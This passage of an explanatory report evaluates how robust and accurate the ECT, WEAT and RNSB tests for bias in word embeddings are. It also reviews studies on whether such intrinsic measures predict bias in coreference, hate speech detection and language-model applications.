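| Religion, group words | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Religion, concept words | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

ECT never has the lowest score of the three, and Spliethöver and Wachsmuth judge it the most robust test overall. But its advantage over WEAT comes entirely from Numberbatch, where it scores higher in all six comparisons and averages 0.91 to WEAT's 0.81. On GloVe, WEAT scores higher in five comparisons and ties in one, with an average of 0.89 to ECT's 0.86.

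The way d is standardised probably explains this pattern. In an embedding with little bias, d divides a small gap by a small standard deviation, so a few words can change it a lot. In GloVe, strong associations push d towards the top of its scale, where it has less room to vary. If this is right, WEAT is least stable when a tester most needs a steady score, to check that an embedding has little bias left.

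The paper's text makes WEAT look worse than its table does. The text says WEAT's robustness varies strongly, from 0.57 to 1.00, but those figures match the table's RNSB row. WEAT's scores in the table range from 0.67 to 0.98.

Changing the group words usually reduced robustness more than changing the concept words. For ethnicity in GloVe, ECT's robustness was 0.74 when the names changed but 0.98 when the positive and negative words changed. ECT's formula would lead us to expect this, since each group word affects a whole ranking. The group lists were also shorter, and all three tests varied most with short lists. However, long lists did not always give stable results. RNSB's robustness on GloVe was only 0.59 and 0.57 when the long list of positive and negative words varied, but 0.78 with the 290 professions.

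### What a robustness score leaves out

Because robustness is a share of the scale, a high value can still allow large changes in the score. WEAT's 0.79 for ethnicity in GloVe means that d spanned an average of 0.84 across the runs, more than the 0.8 threshold for a large effect in Cohen's d. Its 0.70 for religion means an average span of 1.20. These spans are gaps between the most extreme of 100 runs, which include very short lists, so a typical tester would see less variation. The gaps are still far too large to compare two embeddings using different subsets of the same list.

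The comparison between tests also depends on how much of its scale each one uses. ECT rarely falls below 0 for real embeddings, so about half of its scale usually goes unused. Counting only the upper half would lower ECT's score for ethnicity in GloVe from 0.74 to 0.48 and WEAT's from 0.79 to 0.58.

A test that returned 0.3 for every embedding would have a robustness of 1 but would be useless. RNSB shows this problem most clearly. Shares of 0.55 and 0.45 give a score of only 0.005, so modest imbalances all score close to 0. Its perfect robustness on Numberbatch may therefore mean only that every run scored near 0.

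The number of runs also affects robustness scores, because adding runs can widen the band but never narrow it. An audit with only ten runs would therefore report better scores just because it had fewer runs. In a pilot study, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth found that the scores changed by less than 0.003 on average after 80 runs, so 100 was enough.

### How well the tests separated the two embeddings

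The accuracy scores are much less flattering to all three tests:

| Bias and list varied | ECT | WEAT | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, group words | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ethnicity, concept words | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gender, group words | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Gender, concept words | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Religion, group words | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Religion, concept words | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

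Spliethöver and Wachsmuth conclude that ECT is the least accurate test. They write that it scored lowest in all six cases, although their table shows it tied with WEAT in both religion cases. RNSB did best on gender and religion. They also conclude that no test convincingly separates the two embeddings in every case.

That last conclusion is somewhat too harsh on WEAT. An accuracy of 0.61 corresponds to an average difference in d of 0.44. When the concept words for ethnicity varied, d spanned an average of 0.08 in GloVe and 0.32 in Numberbatch, so the two ranges can have overlapped only slightly, except perhaps with the shortest lists. WEAT distinguished the embeddings fairly reliably here, even though the difference covered a small part of its scale.

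The result for religious group words is much weaker. The average difference in d was 0.16, while the scores spanned a range of 1.20 in GloVe and 1.32 in Numberbatch. A tester with an incomplete list of Christian and Islamic terms could easily have found the opposite order.

ECT's poor results for ethnicity and religion may come from a mismatch between the test and the word lists. The original ECT ranks a single list of words, regardless of whether each is positive or negative. With thousands of words in the ranking, the order probably depends mostly on how closely each word relates to people or religion in general. One group could lie somewhat closer to the negative words without changing that order much. WEAT uses the division into positive and negative words, so these lists suit it better.

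The 290 professions in the gender lists come from the same source as Dev and Phillips's list, so they probably include titles such as "actress", which lower ECT even in an unbiased embedding.

### Whether the audit inverted ECT

ECT's no-bias value, 1, is also its maximum. The accuracy formula requires the no-bias value to be below the maximum, so ECT must be inverted before the formula can be applied. For example, 1 - ECT would work, because it runs from 0 for no bias to 2 for the most bias.

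If ECT scores are not inverted, a correct result looks like a failure. Suppose ECT is 0.70 for GloVe and 0.90 for Numberbatch, which correctly ranks GloVe as more biased. The inverted scores are 0.30 and 0.10, and accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20/2 = 0.55. If an auditor used the raw scores and treated 0 as the no-bias value, accuracy would be 0.5 - 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40.

Neither the paper nor the README for the audit's code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *ijcai-21* page, mentions an inversion. The paper gives ECT's range as -1 to 1, which is the raw scale. It also notes that Numberbatch's bias is low by RNSB and WEAT but leaves ECT out of that remark, as one might expect if the ECT plots showed high raw scores. According to the README, the ECT function came from Dev and Phillips's published code, and the auditors saw no need to verify it separately, though they checked their versions of WEAT and RNSB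 against published results.

This suggests that the raw scores were used, but another part of the program could have inverted them. Anyone who wants to rely on the ECT column should check the code first.

The meaning of the individual results depends on whether the ECT scores were inverted. If they were not, the accuracy values below 0.5 for gender mean that ECT correctly rated Numberbatch as less biased, and those above 0.5 for ethnicity and religion mean that it ranked the two embeddings in the wrong order. Either way, ECT barely separated the two embeddings. Inverting the scores would put all six accuracy values between about 0.46 and 0.52, still below WEAT's in every case.

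Reused code has caused errors in this field before. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of methods that adapt WEAT to language models, traced some inconsistent results to a program that retrieved vectors for characters instead of words from the ELMo model. A second research group had built on this program and inherited the mistake. After the reviewers corrected such errors, results that had seemed to conflict became more alike.

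### How much the reference embeddings can support

The accuracy scores depend on the assumption that GloVe is more biased than Numberbatch. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth acknowledge that nobody knows the true level of bias in either, and that low accuracy could mean the embeddings differ less in bias than assumed.

The choice of references may also favour WEAT and RNSB, because it was based partly on results from those two tests. Part of the evidence that GloVe is biased came from the original WEAT study, and part of the evidence that Numberbatch is less biased came from Sweeney and Najafian, who introduced RNSB. Any advantage can't be overwhelming, since WEAT still scored only 0.54 on religion.

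The six accuracy values for each test also come from a single pair of embeddings, GloVe and Numberbatch. These differ in their sources and training as well as in their bias, and any of those differences could affect a score. The values for group words and concept words are nearly identical because both compare the same embeddings with mostly the same words, so the audit provides closer to three observations per test than six.

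Both references are large, general-purpose embeddings, which limits the results further. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, a follow-up on bias in news articles, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) warn that small training corpora and differences in word frequency can make measures such as WEAT less accurate. A historian with a few million words of newspaper text shouldn't expect the stability that the audit found in GloVe.

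As a better design for future work, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth suggest constructing biased and unbiased training texts and training the reference embeddings on them. The auditor would then know which embedding should score higher and could vary the bias while keeping the algorithm the same.

### Changing an embedding and watching the application

A test is also more trustworthy if it predicts unfair behaviour in programs that use the embedding. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked whether WEAT does this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, a 2020 preprint published in 2021. They trained hundreds of models for two tasks, using word2vec and fastText embeddings.

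The first task was coreference resolution, in which a program identifies who a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the program should link "he" to the physician. The WinoBias test set contains such sentences in two versions, one with the pronoun that fits the stereotype and one with the other. The bias score is the difference in the program's performance between the two versions.

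The second task was detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish. For English, the researchers labelled 10,000 test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither, then compared the detector's performance across the groups. For Spanish, they also measured bias against migrants. They measured performance by precision, the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, and recall, the share of hateful tweets that the detector flagged.

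They made some embeddings less biased than normal and others more biased. One method removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text. The other, Attract-Repel, moved chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart after training. They then calculated the correlation between d and the bias of each application.

If d were a dependable guide, every combination of task, language and algorithm should have shown a clear positive correlation. None of the combined plots showed one that held up across conditions:

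- For coreference, word2vec had a moderate positive correlation for both precision and recall, but fastText had no significant correlation.
- For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. For recall, a moderate positive correlation among embeddings altered after training offset a moderate negative one among those altered through the text.
- For Spanish hate speech, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants had an overall positive correlation with d.

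The results for the unmodified English embeddings were already hard to reconcile with a simple link between WEAT scores and gaps in the hate speech detector's performance. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. Changing the embedding algorithm reversed the gap, although the training tweets were the same. The gap in recall was about the same for both algorithms, even though their WEAT scores varied.

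Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend that developers stop using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing and instead test the application itself. They still consider WEAT a good descriptive measure for studying human texts.

Their study doesn't cover linear projection or hard debiasing, the methods for which papers most often report WEAT and ECT together. They left these out because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that words keep their old neighbours after this kind of debiasing, so they expected WEAT to fall without any change in the application. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

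### The same experiment with matching word lists

A weak correlation is less surprising if the two measures concern different stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used the standard WEAT lists, which cover careers and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. WinoBias concerns occupations such as physician and secretary. An embedding could become less biased about mathematics while its bias about secretaries stayed the same.

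Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with lists taken from the application data. For WinoBias, the target sets were its stereotypically male and female occupations. One attribute set was "he" and "him", and the other was "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated rank correlations between the scores and the performance gaps. The ranges below cover word2vec and fastText, and gaps in precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall).

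| Application measure | WEAT, matching lists | WEAT, standard lists | RNSB, matching lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | -0.22 to 0.11 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Hate speech, gender | -0.14 to 0.33 | -0.25 to 0.24 | -0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, race | -0.23 to 0.24 | -0.17 to 0.08 | -0.15 to 0.29 |

WEAT predicted bias in coreference very well with matching lists, and better than RNSB did, but it predicted almost nothing with the standard lists. The earlier negative result for coreference is therefore better explained by the mismatch between the lists than by WEAT's formula.

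The contrast is slightly less clean than it looks, because Katô and Miyao also changed which words they debiased. They altered the embeddings using an expanded version of whichever lists they measured bias with, either the WinoBias occupations or the standard WEAT lists. The near-zero correlations show that changing associations with mathematics, careers and the arts had little effect on how the program treated physicians and secretaries. They don't show how well the standard lists would predict differences among ready-made embeddings, where biases about careers and occupations may be correlated.

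The high correlations also come from embeddings that the researchers had shifted in both directions on the tested words. Ready-made embeddings usually differ by less and in more ways, so the correlation among them would probably be lower.

Even in this favourable case, d = 0 did not mean the application was fair. Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with no bias by WEAT could still produce an F1 gap of about 0.1 between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Opposing biases in individual words could contribute to the gap, since Schröder and colleagues proved that they can cancel out to give d = 0. The coreference program also learns from its own training data, which tests of the embedding don't cover.

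For hate speech, only one of the twelve WEAT correlations that used matching word lists was significant (0.33, p = 0.021), about what chance would produce. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful, so single-word associations predict little about how the detector will classify whole tweets.

There may still be a weak link. If an embedding ties African American-sounding words more closely to hateful ones, the detector should flag more tweets containing those words, both hateful and harmless, which would raise the group's recall and lower its precision. Katô and Miyao predicted the direction of these changes for both race and gender. They considered the match with their predictions poor because the correlations were small, but all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall with matching lists have the predicted sign. These eight results are not independent,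 because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions. Still, the pattern suggests that F1 is a poor choice for this comparison, because the two changes partly cancel out in it.

### What this evidence says about ECT

Neither study of static embeddings tested ECT, so its weaker results in Bias Silhouette Analysis can't be checked against results on coreference or hate speech. WEAT's correlation of up to 0.91 isn't evidence for ECT, since the two tests often rank embeddings differently.

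Adding ECT to the experiment would also take some care, because ECT doesn't record the direction of a bias. The 45 modified embeddings range from strongly stereotypical to the reverse, and the WinoBias score changes sign along with them. ECT should be highest near the middle of that range and lower at both ends, so its correlation with the WinoBias score across all 45 could be close to 0 even if ECT tracked the amount of bias perfectly. Comparing ECT with the absolute size of the performance gap would avoid this problem.

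The original RNSB had the same problem. Katô and Miyao replaced it with a signed version, which subtracts one group's average probability from the other's and divides the difference by their sum. A reversed stereotype then gives a score with the opposite sign.

The five embeddings in VERB provide some evidence on both ECT and WEAT. WEAT ranked them in the same order as the outside task did. ECT was also a reasonable guide, since its rank correlation with the task was 0.70. Five embeddings are too few to establish that WEAT was better, and four of them came from variations on one debiasing method.

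### Studies of language models

The link between bias tests and applications is no clearer for models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) compared several bias measures on five models, including three versions of BERT. They did not include ECT, but some of the measures were adaptations of WEAT, such as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into a simple sentence before measuring similarity.

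Delobelle and colleagues compared these measures with two coreference scores and with BiasInBios, a task in which a program predicts people's occupations from their biographies. BiasInBios measures bias as the difference between men and women in the share of correct predictions. The researchers report "no tangible evidence" that bias in the models relates to bias in the applications, and recommend avoiding measures based on embeddings.

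The 2021 preprint of *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* gives correlations with BiasInBios of -0.74 for SEAT, and -0.80 and -0.53 for two other adaptations of WEAT. Delobelle and colleagues say negative values are expected because BiasInBios scores rise with bias. But WEAT-style scores also rise with the strength of a stereotype, so two accurate measures should correlate positively unless the tester entered the lists in reverse. With five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 0.05 level, and none of these does. The study is too small to show whether the measures are related.

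Delobelle and colleagues' stronger evidence is about consistency. They drew 20 random sets of professions and scored each one with different sentence templates in the same BERT model. Scores from "This is the ..." and "That is the ..." had a correlation of only 0.55 when they used the vector for the whole sentence, but 0.97 when they used the vector for the inserted word. Static embeddings avoid this problem because they don't need sentence templates.

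Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures across a larger sample of 19 language models. They found that the two don't necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches in what they measure and for noise in the test data. Katô and Miyao point out that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so the range of bias may have been too narrow to reveal a relationship.

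### Human readers as a standard

Someone who uses an embedding to study texts may have no application to test. They need to know whether the measured associations match what readers take from the texts. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (2025) examined this in an experiment, using texts and measures from an earlier study of how ethnic groups are implicitly stigmatised. Participants' perceptions of how the texts presented the groups agreed with a word embedding model's estimates across the experimental conditions.

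The researchers interpret this agreement as evidence that embedding-based measures of implicit stereotypes are valid. It supports the view of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that such measures can describe human texts even if they predict an application's behaviour poorly. But the agreement concerns one set of texts and measures, so it can't show whether WEAT or ECT would match readers' perceptions more closely.
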